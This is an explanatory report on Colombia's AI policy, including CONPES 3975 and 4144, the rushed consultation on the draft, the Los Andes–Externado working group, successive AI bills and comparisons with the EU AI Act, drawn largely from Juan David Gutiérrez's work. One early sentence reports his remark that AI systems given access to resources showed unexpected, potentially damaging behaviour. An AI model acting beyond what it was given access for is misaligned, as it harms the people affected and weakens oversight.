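# Juan David Gutiérrez on Colombia's AI Policy and AI Bills

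## Who Juan David Gutiérrez is and how Colombia makes AI policy

Juan David Gutiérrez is a Colombian lawyer and public-policy scholar who teaches at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. He writes, mostly in Spanish, about how governments use artificial intelligence and might regulate it, and he co-coordinates a working group that sends proposals on the subject to the Colombian Congress. Colombia has had its current national AI policy since February 2025, but it still has no general AI law. The government's bill lapsed in June 2026 without a vote, and successor bills are at an early stage.

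Gutiérrez is an associate professor at the university's School of Government, where he directs a master's programme in law, technology and digital society. He leads Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos (Public Algorithm Systems), a research project that tracks the automated systems public bodies use. According to a profile by his Oxford college, St Antony's College (*Juan David Gutierréz*), he also belongs to the expert group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative, and advises UNESCO and other United Nations agencies on AI governance.

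His earlier career was in competition law, which covers cartels and monopolies. A biography at the University of Haifa lists a law degree from the Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá, a master's in law from Bologna and Rotterdam, and a doctorate in public policy from Oxford. It also lists him as a teacher of competition law at Javeriana, director of the Latin American chapter of ASCOLA, an association of competition-law scholars, and, from 2018, an adviser to the International Competition Network, where the world's competition authorities meet. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government lists him as the founder of Avante Abogados, a Bogotá competition-law firm. Competition lawyers spend much of their time on what enforcement agencies can do and how well they do it, a concern that recurs in his writing on AI.

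In the introduction to a collection of work from their university, *Inteligencia artificial*, Gutiérrez and Manrique (2025) describe AI tools as computer systems that run on data and can, with varying degrees of autonomy, solve problems or reach goals set by people. Gutiérrez used much the same definition on television in September 2026. According to Universidad de los Andes' *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial extinguir a la humanidad?* (2026), he told Noticias RCN that companies were giving such systems access to resources and then seeing unexpected behaviour, some of which could do real damage.

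The main sources for Gutiérrez's views on Colombian policy are his blog (forogpp.com), his personal site (juangutierrez.co), his press columns, and the opinions he sends to Congress under his own name. The working group is the other large source, though it is more awkward to use.

### The working group

The School of Government at the Universidad de los Andes and the law faculty of the Universidad Externado, also in Bogotá, have run the multi-stakeholder working group on AI regulation (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor) since October 2023. Gutiérrez coordinates it with Sandra Ortiz, who heads Externado's department of law, communications and information technology. The group aims to bring together officials, companies, unions, civil-society organisations and academics to produce material that legislators can use. In a submission to Congress dated 26 March 2026, the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026)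 counted twelve sessions and more than 500 participants.

The first session, on 6 October 2023, drew 35 people. Later sessions covered intellectual property, the courts, elections, human rights, work and education. The fourth, on 28 May 2024, dealt with the early AI bills. Its agenda, in Universidad de los Andes' *Cuarta sesión de la mesa de trabajo multiactor* (2024), lists a senator presenting two Senate bills from 2023 and a law professor speaking on what Colombia could learn from the EU's AI Act. The ninth, in May 2025, examined the new national policy. The eleventh, on 29 October 2025, was the first devoted entirely to drafting proposals on a bill, in this case the government's.

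The organisers publish minutes, and several sessions were streamed live on YouTube. They also apply the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Relatoria mesa de trabajo multiactor Regulacion IA Sesion 12* (2026) states the rule at the top, just above an agenda that lists Ortiz and Gutiérrez as opening the meeting. The minutes usually identify who welcomed the participants and who gave a talk, but they don't name the speakers in the discussion that follows.

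This limits what can be attributed to Gutiérrez. For example, most of the proposals in the March 2026 submission come from other people. He and Ortiz signed the covering letter, and he wrote up the document, sorting the data by hand in a spreadsheet and using the AI model Claude to help group contributions by article and chapter. He labelled each proposal as the consensus of a small group or as an individual view, and recorded the points on which participants disagreed. Contributors were named only as an exception, when they asked for or accepted credit. Gutiérrez also sent in individual comments of his own in March 2026 and added footnotes on what earlier sessions had discussed.

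His signature therefore shows that he thought the collection worth sending to Congress, but hardly that he agreed with all of it, since some of the proposals contradict each other. The word "consensus" also needs some care, because the agreement reached at the eleventh session came from eight small groups that had talked for about an hour and a half. More than 200 people registered for the session, 135 had connected when it began, and 35 were still there at the end.

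### Policy documents, bills and statutory laws

Colombia has made AI policy by two routes, and Gutiérrez has commented on both. The first is the CONPES document, named after the National Council for Economic and Social Policy. The president chairs this council, ministers sit on it, and the National Planning Department prepares its papers. A CONPES document sets out a diagnosis and a plan, and assigns actions to government bodies, normally with deadlines and estimated costs. Because Congress does not vote on it, the document cannot ban a use of AI, impose duties on a company or create a fine, and a later government can replace it with another document.

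Those things require a law. An ordinary bill needs four favourable votes, one in a standing committee of each chamber (the "first debate") and one each in the full Senate and the full House. The president then signs it or returns it with objections. Before a committee votes, the legislators assigned to the bill submit a first-debate report, in which they recommend passing or shelving it and usually propose a revised text. The president can also send a message of urgency, which gives Congress a short deadline and allows the committees of both chambers to hold the first debate together.

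Many Colombian bills fail because they run out of time. The congressional year, or legislature, runs from 20 July to 20 June. According to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.1* (2025), which cites article 190 of Law 5 of 1992, an ordinary bill that has passed its first debate in either chamber carries over to the next legislature at the stage it had reached. Otherwise it lapses. A bill that carries over still has at most two legislatures in total to pass.

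Two general AI bills received favourable reports but never got a committee vote. The report on Bill 442 of 2025, reproduced in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia para primer debate* (2025), is dated 16 June 2025, four days before the legislature closed and the bill lapsed. Its successor, Bill 043, had more time and more support. President Gustavo Petro sent a message of urgency in September 2025, and the favourable report appeared on 12 December in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025). The committees still had six months to vote on the bill but did not.

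Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) attributes the end of Bill 043 to the limit of two legislatures. That does not fit the dates, because the ministries filed the bill in the 2025–2026 legislature and it had used only one. The lack of a first debate is enough to explain why the bill was archived. Either way, as the lawyer Sergio Michelsen explained in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026), Congress cannot pick up an archived bill where it left off, so supporters have to file a new text and go through every debate again.

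Statutory laws (*leyes estatutarias*) are even harder to pass. The constitution requires them for regulating fundamental rights and a few other subjects. A statutory bill needs the votes of more than half of all members of each chamber, not just those present. Congress must also pass it within a single legislature, so it cannot carry over to the next. The Constitutional Court then reviews the text before the president can sign it. Colombia's general data-protection law of 2012 went through this procedure. An AI bill that deals substantially with personal data may have to do the same, and if its sponsor uses the ordinary procedure instead, the Court could later strike the law down for that reason.

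### From 2019 to the end of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The government approves CONPES 3975, a policy on digital transformation and AI |
| 2023 | Members of Congress file early AI bills, among them Bill 200, a statutory bill in the House |
| October 2023 | The working group holds its first session |
| 2024 | Bill 154 follows Bill 200 |
| 14 February 2025 | The government approves CONPES 4144, the national AI policy |
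| June 2025 | Bill 442 lapses |
| July 2025 | The ministries of science and of information technology file Bill 043 |
| 26 March 2026 | The working group sends Congress its proposals on Bill 043 |
| 19 June 2026 | Bill 043 lapses without a vote |
| July 2026 | Members of the outgoing governing party, the Historic Pact, file Bill 025 in the House |
| August 2026 | Abelardo de la Espriella succeeds Petro as president |
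| October 2026 | New general AI bills are pending in both chambers |

General AI bills are a small share of the Colombian bills that deal with AI. In March 2026, the database on AI regulation in Latin America kept by Gutiérrez's project listed 28 pending Colombian bills that dealt with AI in some way, according to his and Ortiz's letter to Congress. That count covers the Congress whose final legislative year ended in June. Later counts cover only general AI bills and differ slightly. In September, Lozano wrote in Revista Raya that there were at least three new ones. A month later, in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, Lozano (2026) mentioned two, one from July in the House and one by Senator John Amaya Rodríguez.

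The House bill is Bill 025 of 2026. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer consulted by Semana, said it largely repeats the articles of Bill 043, with some changes to the principles, such as those on local knowledge and free competition. Much of what Gutiérrez and the working group wrote about Bill 043 should therefore still apply. The new bill's prospects are doubtful. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, another lawyer consulted by the magazine, expected the new government not to back it as it stands. The bill must pass its first debate by 20 June 2027.

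### The European model

Much of the Colombian debate is about how closely to follow the EU AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets duties for uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The Act bans a few practices outright, including subliminal manipulation and the social scoring of citizens. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives as examples tools for analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, document it and demonstrate compliance, while whoever deploys it is responsible mainly for human oversight and monitoring. Arias Rivera (2026), in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*, considers this division important for a country that mostly imports its AI.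 A third tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a person, and synthetic images, audio and video must be labelled. Most software falls outside these categories and has no new duties under them. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large systems on which other products run.

The timetable has changed since Colombian legislators began to work from the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's digital rules. The part on AI became law as Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. It kept the Act's tiers and mostly changed the dates, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose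 models since August 2025. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, except for its central part, the high-risk rules. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also added a prohibition, in effect since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

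The delay was partly because Europe was not ready. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and so was official guidance. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that several member states had still not appointed authorities to supervise the rules. No European company has yet had to follow the provisions on high-risk systems, which Colombian drafters have borrowed from most.

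## The national AI policy of 2025 and the consultation on its draft

Colombia's first national AI policy was mainly about digital technology in general. President Iván Duque's government approved it in November 2019 as CONPES 3975. CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) had four aims: to lower the barriers that keep companies and public bodies from adopting digital technology, to create conditions for digital innovation, to train people, and to prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI would bring. Only the last was specifically about AI. The plan was to take five years and cost about 121,619 million pesos.

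The 2019 policy ended in 2022, according to its successor, CONPES 4144, which CONPES published as *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). In it, Gustavo Petro's government credits the earlier policy with 21 actions on AI and related technologies, but notes that the policy did not deal with how AI should be governed.

Before the new policy was ready, the science ministry, MinCiencias, launched an AI roadmap in February 2024. It set out five "routes" for innovation, including one for education and research and one for new industries. It also called for effective governance structures. Its suggestions included ethics audits, research on regulation and giving different groups a say in AI policy decisions.

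Gutiérrez and others criticised the time the government allowed for comments on the draft of CONPES 4144. There is no known column, blog post or interview in which he assesses the policy's content, the 2019 policy or the roadmap.

### What CONPES 4144 contains

The government approved the policy on 14 February 2025. Its general aim is to build the country's capacity to research, develop, adopt and use AI ethically and sustainably. The government judged this capacity to be low, mainly on the basis of three international rankings from 2023. Colombia came 48th of 62 countries in the Global AI Index, 53rd of 193 in the Government AI Readiness Index and fifth of 12 in the Latin American AI index. Research was the weakest area by far. On the Global AI Index, where the leading country gets 100 points, Colombia scored 1.3 for research, development and innovation, against 46 for implementation.

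The rankings give less support to the government's claim that governance is one of the main problems. In the other two indices, governance was Colombia's best category, with about 75 and 73 points out of 100. The government attributes these scores mostly to rules Colombia already had on matters such as data protection and cybersecurity. That is plausible, and there is more direct evidence of a gap in governance. Since 2023 an inter-agency group on AI had brought together the presidency, the planning department, the foreign ministry and the ministries of science and of information technology, but no formal instrument defined what it could do. The government also had not settled how companies, universities, local authorities or civil society would take part.

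Much of the diagnosis concerns problems more basic than AI. About 36% of households had no internet connection, fixed or mobile. The share was 63% among the poorest fifth of households and 7% among the richest. The government also found too little good data for building AI systems, and data that poorly represented women, young people, ethnic groups and others. Colombia scored zero for cultural and linguistic diversity in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

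The policy has six objectives, which the government divides into 25 lines of action.

| Objective | Lines of action | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 3 | Governance arrangements; anticipating change; checking that the public and private sectors apply ethical principles |
| Data and infrastructure | 5 | Internet access; computing capacity; representative data; data exchange; data skills in national and local government |
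| Research, development and innovation | 4 | Investment; scientific output and technology transfer; cooperation; support for companies that innovate |
| Skills and digital talent | 4 | Access to courses; the education system; specialist workers; public understanding of AI |
| Risk mitigation | 6 | Digital security; jobs; privacy; intellectual property; equity and the environment; physical and mental harm |
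| Use and adoption | 3 | Public bodies; companies; economic, social and environmental projects |

These lines contain 106 actions for public bodies to carry out by 2030, at a total cost of about 479,273 million pesos, a figure the government describes as indicative. *Access Alert*, from the consultancy Access Partnership, puts this at 115.9 million US dollars. That is an average of about 19 million dollars a year over the policy's six years, or about 1.1 million per action in total. The total is nearly four times the 2019 budget, before adjusting for inflation, and the 2019 budget had to cover digital technology as a whole. It is still a modest amount for a plan that includes internet access and computing infrastructure.

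The ministries of information technology and of science lead the work. The cover also lists the planning department, the presidency and the ministries of education, labour, trade and defence as responsible bodies. The government says an "open, participatory" governance model with many stakeholders is desirable and should be based partly on legal instruments and high-level technical advice. The wording does not specify how much power anyone outside government would have. This question became relevant again a few months later, when Bill 043 proposed to make a single ministry, MinCiencias, the National AI Authority.

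### Nine days to comment

The planning department published a draft of the policy on 6 August 2024 and gave the public until 15 August to comment. On the day of publication, nine organisations and Gutiérrez wrote to ask for an extension to 28 August. The digital-rights group Fundación Karisma was the first signatory. The others included the press-freedom foundation FLIP, the data company Datasketch, Fundación Corona and the internet centre at the Universidad del Rosario. Gutiérrez signed as an associate professor at the Universidad de los Andes, not on behalf of the working group. He therefore endorsed the reasons in the letter, but it is unclear whether he wrote any of them.

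The signatories' main complaint was that the consultation was disproportionately short. Government bodies had had more than seven months to work on the project, which the minister of information technology, Mauricio Lizcano, had announced in January. Organisations outside government had nine days to read a long document, agree on a position and write it up, while Congress was also considering AI bills. The signatories named several subjects that needed a proper debate, including the use of personal data to feed AI systems, the use of AI by public bodies and its effects on human rights, and the gaps between regions and between men and women. They warned that a rushed process would weaken the legitimacy of both the diagnosis and the plan.

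Some details in the letter are weaker than its general point. The signatories said the consultation period was less than a working week, but there were six working days after the day of publication, excluding the public holiday on 7 August. They linked their request to a rule that allows fifteen calendar days for comments on draft regulations before the president signs them. Fifteen calendar days from 6 August would have ended on 21 August, but the date they requested was the fifteenth working day, if the day of publication counts as the first. A CONPES document is also not a regulation awaiting the president's signature, so the rule could serve only as a comparison. The signatories seem to have recognised this, since they also appealed to good practice.

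The planning department is not known to have replied publicly or moved the deadline. In the approved policy, CONPES reported that the consultation included more than 15 technical round tables with 150 representatives of public bodies, companies, universities, multilateral organisations, civil society and citizens. The round tables produced more than 200 proposals for action.

Both accounts can be true. The letter acknowledges that Karisma took part in one of the consultation exercises, on 22 May 2024, but objects that the exercise dealt narrowly with proposals for implementation and left no room for Karisma's wider concerns. The disagreement is therefore about what people were consulted on, and when. A round table held before there is a draft can give officials new ideas, but participants cannot check what officials do with those ideas until they have the text and time to read it. The government's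 figures count the people and the proposals but do not show how many of the proposals ended up among the 106 actions.

Officials revised the text before approval, including on personal data. In the August draft, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a heading in the diagnosis referred to the "potential" violation of privacy rights, and the matching line of action was to monitor violations. In the approved policy, the heading refers to a "high" level of violation, and the line of action is to reduce it. For intellectual property, the task is still only to monitor. The approved diagnosis also includes unrepresentative data as a problem in its heading on data quality. In the draft, representativeness appeared only in the heading of the matching line of action.

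These changes go in the direction the signatories wanted, but no evidence links them to the letter, in which the signatories asked for time and proposed no wording. The changes are also to headings, and the measures under a more firmly worded heading may not be any stronger.

A more important difference for judging the consultation is that the draft's table of contents lists no section on financing or monitoring, while the approved policy has both. The people who commented in August therefore probably did not know what the plan would cost or how the government would track it. They would have needed a second round of consultation once the figures existed, rather than a longer comment period.

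### Whether more participation was worth the delay

The government had a reasonable case for moving quickly. The previous policy had ended in 2022, AI was changing fast, and any mistakes could be corrected in a later CONPES document. The ministries could also argue that they had already heard from many of the same groups in the round tables.

But this is a poor defence of the August deadline in particular. The signatories asked for 13 more days, and the government then took 183 days from the original deadline to approve the policy. It presumably spent some of that time costing the plan and negotiating it between ministries, which it could have kept doing while comments came in, so the extension probably wouldn't have delayed anything.

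The argument from cost is stronger against more ambitious forms of participation. In October 2024, between the draft and the approved policy, the working group devoted its sixth session to AI and democracy. *Resumen de la sexta mesa multiactor sobre regulación de IA en Colombia* summarizes the session. Gutiérrez edited and expanded the summary from the output of NotebookLM, an AI tool for querying documents. According to the summary, institutions dominate the governance of AI in Colombia, and universities, companies and civil society participate too little. It recommends spaces for collaboration, such as deliberative citizens' assemblies. These conclusions come from the group's discussion and are not necessarily Gutiérrez's own.

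An assembly of that kind takes months to organise, because someone has to recruit the members, inform them and give them time to deliberate. Holding one for every CONPES document would be excessive. The case is stronger for a policy meant to last until 2030, since Petro's term ended in August 2026 and the plan will need support from people who had no part in writing it. Assemblies might also have raised subjects that officials treated lightly. For example, CONPES 4144 mentions disinformation as a risk, but none of the headings of its 25 lines of action refers to democracy or elections.

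### The ninth session

Three months after the government approved the policy, the working group discussed its governance provisions at its ninth session, held on 21 May 2025 at the Universidad Externado. The session was part of an international week of events on open government. Open Gov Week's *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025) lists the planning department, the two universities and the civil-society members of Colombia's Open State Committee as hosts.

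The agenda, Mesa Multiactor Inteligencia Artificial's *Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025), lists Gutiérrez, his co-coordinator Sandra Ortiz and Viviana Morán of the planning department as the meeting's opening speakers. The main talk was by Carolina Cornejo, regional coordinator for the Americas at the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of 77 national governments, more than 150 local ones and thousands of civil-society organisations. Her slides, *Hacia una gobernanza abierta y multiactor de la IA* (2025), describe a model in which government and civil society define the agenda together and then agree on action plans with specific commitments. This goes further than a comment period, in which officials have already decided what the document is about.

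A panel on the principles and functions of multi-stakeholder governance followed, with Viviana Vanegas, the planning department's director of digital development; Claudia Bustamante, the head of the communications regulator; Armando Navarro of Fundación Corona; and Ortiz. Fundación Corona had signed the August 2024 letter asking for more time, and was now due to discuss the finished policy with the planning department, which had set the deadline.

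The agenda set aside the last hour for participants to draft a model legal instrument for open, multi-stakeholder governance of AI, which was close to what the government had found lacking in its diagnosis. An hour is very little time for such a task, and the agenda does not show whether the participants agreed on a text. There is also no record of what Gutiérrez said. He was scheduled to open the session and was neither a panellist nor the moderator, so any governance model discussed that morning cannot safely be attributed to him.

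By then the policy was final, and the session could influence only how the government carried it out. But the rules on who sits on a governance body and what it may decide were still open, and the diagnosis in CONPES 4144 had been less specific about them than about any other part of the plan. Any powers over private companies would have to come from Congress, where members had been filing AI bills since before the government published its draft. CONPES counts at least seven in the 2023–2024 legislature, some based on risk, some on self-regulation and others on particular uses of AI. The government saw this variety as a sign that Colombia had not agreed on its priorities.

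## The first AI bills of 2023 and 2024 and the European model

Members of Congress began filing AI bills in 2023. Gutiérrez described five pending bills to the working group's fourth session on 28 May 2024. According to the minutes, Universidad de los Andes' *Cuarta mesa multi-actor sobre regulación de IA en Colombia* (2024), he stressed how different their approaches were. Senate Bill 059 of 2023 set out general principles and created an advisory commission. Bill 091 dealt with duties to disclose the use of AI, and Bill 130 with its use in recruiting and evaluating workers. Bill 225 of 2024 increased the fine for impersonating someone if the impersonator used AI. Only Bill 200, in the House, resembled the EU AI Act.

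### Bill 200 and Bill 154

Representatives Alirio Uribe, Karyme Cotes and others wrote Bill 200, a statutory bill to define AI and set limits on its development and use. It sorted AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and proposed banning a list of uses that its authors considered harmful to fundamental rights. The last item on the list covered any other activity that involved significant harm to life, health, safety, fundamental rights or the environment, or that threatened "harmonious coexistence" between human beings. The bill also included a principle of safe design and provisions on foreseeing harmful effects.

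In March 2024 Fundación Karisma (2024), the digital-rights group that later led the call for more time on the national policy, told the House First Committee that the bill was unviable and could be counterproductive. Karisma wanted AI rules, but ones that fit the local context and that many different groups had helped draft.

By late May the other four bills had passed their first debate. Gutiérrez told the session that Bill 200 would be archived unless it did the same by the end of the June sittings. But a committee vote alone would not have saved it, because it was a statutory bill that could not carry over and only about three weeks were left.

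The bill lapsed, and Bill 154 replaced it in the next legislature. This was also a statutory bill, and its title was similar, but the sponsors had added a reference to human-rights standards. Uribe and Cotes were now the coordinating rapporteurs, the legislators in charge of the first-debate report. They proposed a public hearing, which the First Committee approved on 17 September 2024, according to Gaceta del Congreso (2024). Congress had not passed Bill 154 by June 2025, so it lapsed too.

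By then Senator David Luna had publicly called for combining the bills into a single text, and in August 2024 Congress set up a temporary commission to reconcile the nine AI bills then pending. MinTIC's *Colombia avanza en la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024) reports that the information-technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, attended its first meeting and called it very important to the government. This was a change of tone from May, when Gutiérrez had taken MinTIC's statements to mean that it saw little reason to regulate, although the science ministry's roadmap had a section on regulation.

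Lizcano's successor, Julián Molina, presented a government draft to legislators in early 2025. He said it brought together many of the initiatives in Congress (MinTIC, 2025). Uribe and Cotes signed the government's bill that year as co-authors (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025).

### The laboratory's rewrite

The most detailed work on Bill 200 connected with Gutiérrez came from students. He and Mariana Rozo direct his school's technology and public-policy laboratory, which has about 70 undergraduate and postgraduate members from several faculties. A team from the laboratory began studying the bill in mid-February 2024 and sent an opinion to the First Committee on 8 April. The opinion showed the original wording and a proposed rewrite side by side, with short justifications. It is credited to the laboratory in the minutes from both universities, including those of Universidad Externado de Colombia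 (2025). Gutiérrez mentioned the opinion at the fourth session but left Camila Lozano, a design graduate who represented the laboratory, to explain it.

The format was practical because legislators could adopt a proposed article without drafting anything. But the laboratory sent the committee its opinion only ten weeks before the legislative session ended, when the committee had not yet received a first-debate report on the bill.

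The laboratory's first conclusion was that the law should define AI and related terms precisely and use them consistently, so that the rules would be easier to interpret and apply. These definitions affect who has to comply. Public bodies use many automated systems to make or support decisions, and some of these systems only follow fixed rules. For example, a program that ranks subsidy applicants by a points formula might be AI under a broad definition and ordinary software under a narrow one. If the definition changed between articles, the agency using the program could be subject to a prohibition but not to the duties meant to prevent the harm, or the other way round.

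The second conclusion was that prohibitions and responsibilities had to be more specific, so that the law would neither trade away rights nor hold back innovation. As an example, Camila Lozano set the catch-all ban alongside the principle of safe design and the provisions on foreseeing harmful effects, which she located in article 18. The ban is hard to reconcile with a duty to foresee harm, because under that duty a company may go ahead if it deals with the risks it finds. The bill therefore needed to make clear where the duty ended and the ban began, and the term "significant harm" hardly does that. For example, a developer could not tell in advance whether the electricity used to train a large model counted as significant harm to the environment.

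Her own objection to the clause is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's conclusion. She argued that harmonious coexistence is impossible if people give priority only to their own species, and that economic activity degrades its surroundings unless it repairs or regenerates them. She considered this already to be significant harm of the kind listed in the clause. That reading would broaden the ban to cover most of the economy. The general demand that prohibitions be specific is more convincing than this example.

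The laboratory also proposed a national AI literacy plan and wanted children to take part in every phase of designing AI systems.

It is not clear that any of this influenced Bill 154. The bill's new title refers to human-rights standards, which fits the laboratory's concern for rights, but Karisma and others shared that concern, and the sponsors are not known to have credited the laboratory with any change.

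### Why regulate, and what the state already uses

At the fourth session, Gutiérrez spoke for half an hour on why, for what purpose and how to regulate AI. He first argued against the view that Colombia has little to regulate because it builds few AI systems. Colombia does build some, he said, and Colombians use many more. He added that a country that stopped making cars would still need traffic rules. The comparison works well for people and organisations that use AI in Colombia, but less well for foreign developers, whom a Colombian authority would find much harder to reach.

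He also pointed to growing numbers of reported AI incidents in two international databases. He acknowledged that the rise could partly reflect better reporting or the larger number of systems available, but thought it should worry anyone who denied that AI carried risks.

His best evidence was a mapping of 113 automated decision systems in the Colombian public sector, which he published with Sarah Muñoz-Cadena and Michelle Castellanos in 2023. According to the slides for his talk, published by Universidad de los Andes, 51 public bodies used the systems, with 93% of them in the executive, 4% in the judiciary and 3% in other independent bodies. Public bodies had developed a high proportion of the systems themselves, which also counts against the idea that Colombia only imports AI.

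The team was already working on a new version. Gutiérrez spoke of more than 300 systems, and his slides give the latest figure as more than 340, from over 600 sources. A wider search also finds older systems that the first one missed, so the increase does not show that the state's use of such systems tripled in a year. But he also reported a proliferation of chatbots in public bodies, so some of the increase was probably real.

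The government published an ethical framework for AI in 2021 and created a public register of algorithms to go with it, but according to Gutiérrez the register never contained more than seven systems. The researchers' first mapping found sixteen times as many. He thought the register stayed small partly because registration was voluntary and agencies had to spend time and money uploading the information and keeping it up to date.

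Gutiérrez argued for algorithmic transparency, meaning that the state should disclose the systems it uses. He based the argument on the right of access to public information, which is a fundamental right in Colombia. A system that helps decide who receives a public service is part of how the state acts, and public money pays for it, so citizens are entitled to know that it exists and how it could affect them. They can also use the information to ask whether an agency needed the system and how it chose it. Colombia already had transparency laws, but none set out what agencies had to publish about their algorithms.

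Congress could pass a law of this kind without agreeing on which uses of AI are high-risk, and it would cost private companies little. Gutiérrez used it to question the common claim that regulation kills innovation, asking how requiring the state to disclose which systems it uses could do that. The example is well chosen, but it answers only the broadest version of the claim, since few people who worry about innovation are thinking of disclosure by public agencies. Disclosure also does nothing about harmful systems in private companies, and a list of public systems doesn't by itself give anyone a remedy. The law is best seen as a first step that Congress could take while it debated the rest of AI regulation.

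### Nine ways to regulate

In his talk, Gutiérrez listed eight regulatory approaches from a paper he was preparing for UNESCO. The consultation version that UNESCO published later in 2024 listed nine. Gutiérrez explains in *AI regulation* that he ordered them from the lightest to the most coercive and that bills often combine several. The table adds where the EU Act and the early Colombian bills seem to fit. The placement of the bills is based mainly on his descriptions of them.

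| Approach | What it involves | EU AI Act and Colombian bills |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Basic propositions to guide ethical development and use | Bill 059 |
| Standards | Technical bodies write standards that guide how organisations apply binding rules | EU standards for high-risk systems |
| Agile and experimental | Organisations test products under looser rules and official supervision, for example in "sandboxes" | EU sandboxes |
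| Facilitating and enabling | The state creates conditions that encourage responsible AI | Bill 059, in part |
| Adapting existing laws | Legislators amend laws on work, crime, health, data and so on | Bills 130 and 225 |
| Transparency mandates | The public gets basic information about AI systems | EU rules on chatbots and synthetic media; Bill 091 |
| Risk-based | Duties depend on the risk of a use in its context | EU risk tiers; Bill 200 |
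| Rights-based | Duties protect individual rights and freedoms | EU rights assessments for some high-risk systems; the bans in Bill 200 |
| Punitive | Criminal or administrative penalties back up mandatory rules | EU fines; Bill 225 |

The order is only a rough guide to how heavily a law will regulate. Adapting existing laws is in the middle of the list, for example, but Bill 225 did so by amending the criminal code. A duty to publish a list of public algorithms comes after sandboxes, although it could be much simpler to run than a sandbox.

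The classification is more useful for separating things that the Colombian debate tended to merge. The EU Act, usually called risk-based, appears in six of the nine rows. Gutiérrez saw the European influence on Bill 200 in its risk categories and its list of prohibited uses. These are the easiest parts to copy into a bill, whereas technical standards and a working supervisor take years to build.

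He also explained that European civil-society organisations had wanted a law based on rights instead of risks. They believed that some uses are unacceptable because they violate a right, regardless of how likely harm is, and that an impact assessment should not make them acceptable. Gutiérrez reported this position without adopting it, and emphasised that one bill can combine the two approaches.

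Gutiérrez thought some matters needed no new law. Colombia's existing rules on data protection, copyright, competition and consumer protection already apply to AI, and someone injured by a defective system can already claim damages under product liability or ordinary civil liability. He said the law regulates what people do with the technology rather than the technology itself, so a bill should specify whether it covers development, purchase or use.

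### Whether to follow Europe

Legislators had good reasons to start from the EU text. Senator Gustavo Moreno, a rapporteur for Bill 059, told the session that members of Congress are often not experts on the subjects they legislate on. For them, a long and heavily negotiated law is a useful source of definitions and categories. Colombian companies that sell AI in Europe will have to comply with the Act anyway, so similar rules in Colombia would save them some work.

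María Lorena Flórez, a law professor at the University of Groningen who had worked at the Universidad de los Andes, spoke about what Colombia could learn from the Act. She was wary of EU law's influence outside the EU, which she called the "Brussels effect". Firms were selling certificates of compliance with the Act in March and April 2024, before the EU had given it final approval. A company could buy one without considering matters important in Colombia, such as indigenous communities and the protection of their languages.

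Most of her lessons concerned weaknesses she saw in the Act. Exceptions for policing and public order had greatly weakened some prohibitions. The general exemption for national security could allow systems that the Act would otherwise ban, such as mass biometric surveillance. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and a large system built from parts that are each classed as lower-risk could escape an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. She also advised Colombia to decide early which bodies would be in charge and to give people a clear way to complain and obtain redress. She saw an opportunity for countries of the global South to lead on rights-based rules, where critics had found gaps in the Act.

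The EU's final Act added rules for general-purpose AI alongside the existing risk tiers and kept the transparency duties. The minutes record her as saying, mistakenly, that these rules had replaced the limited-risk and minimal-risk categories. The error does not affect her main lessons, though it shows how easily a country could misunderstand a law it is copying and carry the mistake into its own.

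In the discussion that followed, one group worried that Colombians were basing their proposals on the European risk model and needed more "sovereignty". Its members thought the greatest risk might be to miss the benefits of AI and remain only consumers of it. They hoped for open-source development and for Colombians to build language models in Spanish. The minutes do not attribute these views to Gutiérrez.

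His own position was more moderate. On a slide presented as a "personal" invitation to let the debate mature, he wrote that Colombia could learn from other countries but should avoid "legal transplants". He explained that policies that succeed abroad depend on institutional, cultural, economic and social structures that copying the text does not reproduce. He also recommended looking at other Latin American bills so that the discussion would not be only about Europe.

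The general rule that foreign law needs adapting does not settle much, since nearly everyone agrees with it. It is more useful when applied to a particular institution, as Gutiérrez did when he discussed enforcement. Most of the pending bills created no new agency and gave the work to the data-protection division of the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, Colombia's consumer and competition authority. He considered its staff very capable but said it lacked the resources for the new tasks. Any law that gives it new tasks should therefore also give it the resources to carry them out. Without them, a Colombian version of the high-risk rules would have little effect on companies that ignored it, while companies that complied would still have to do the paperwork.

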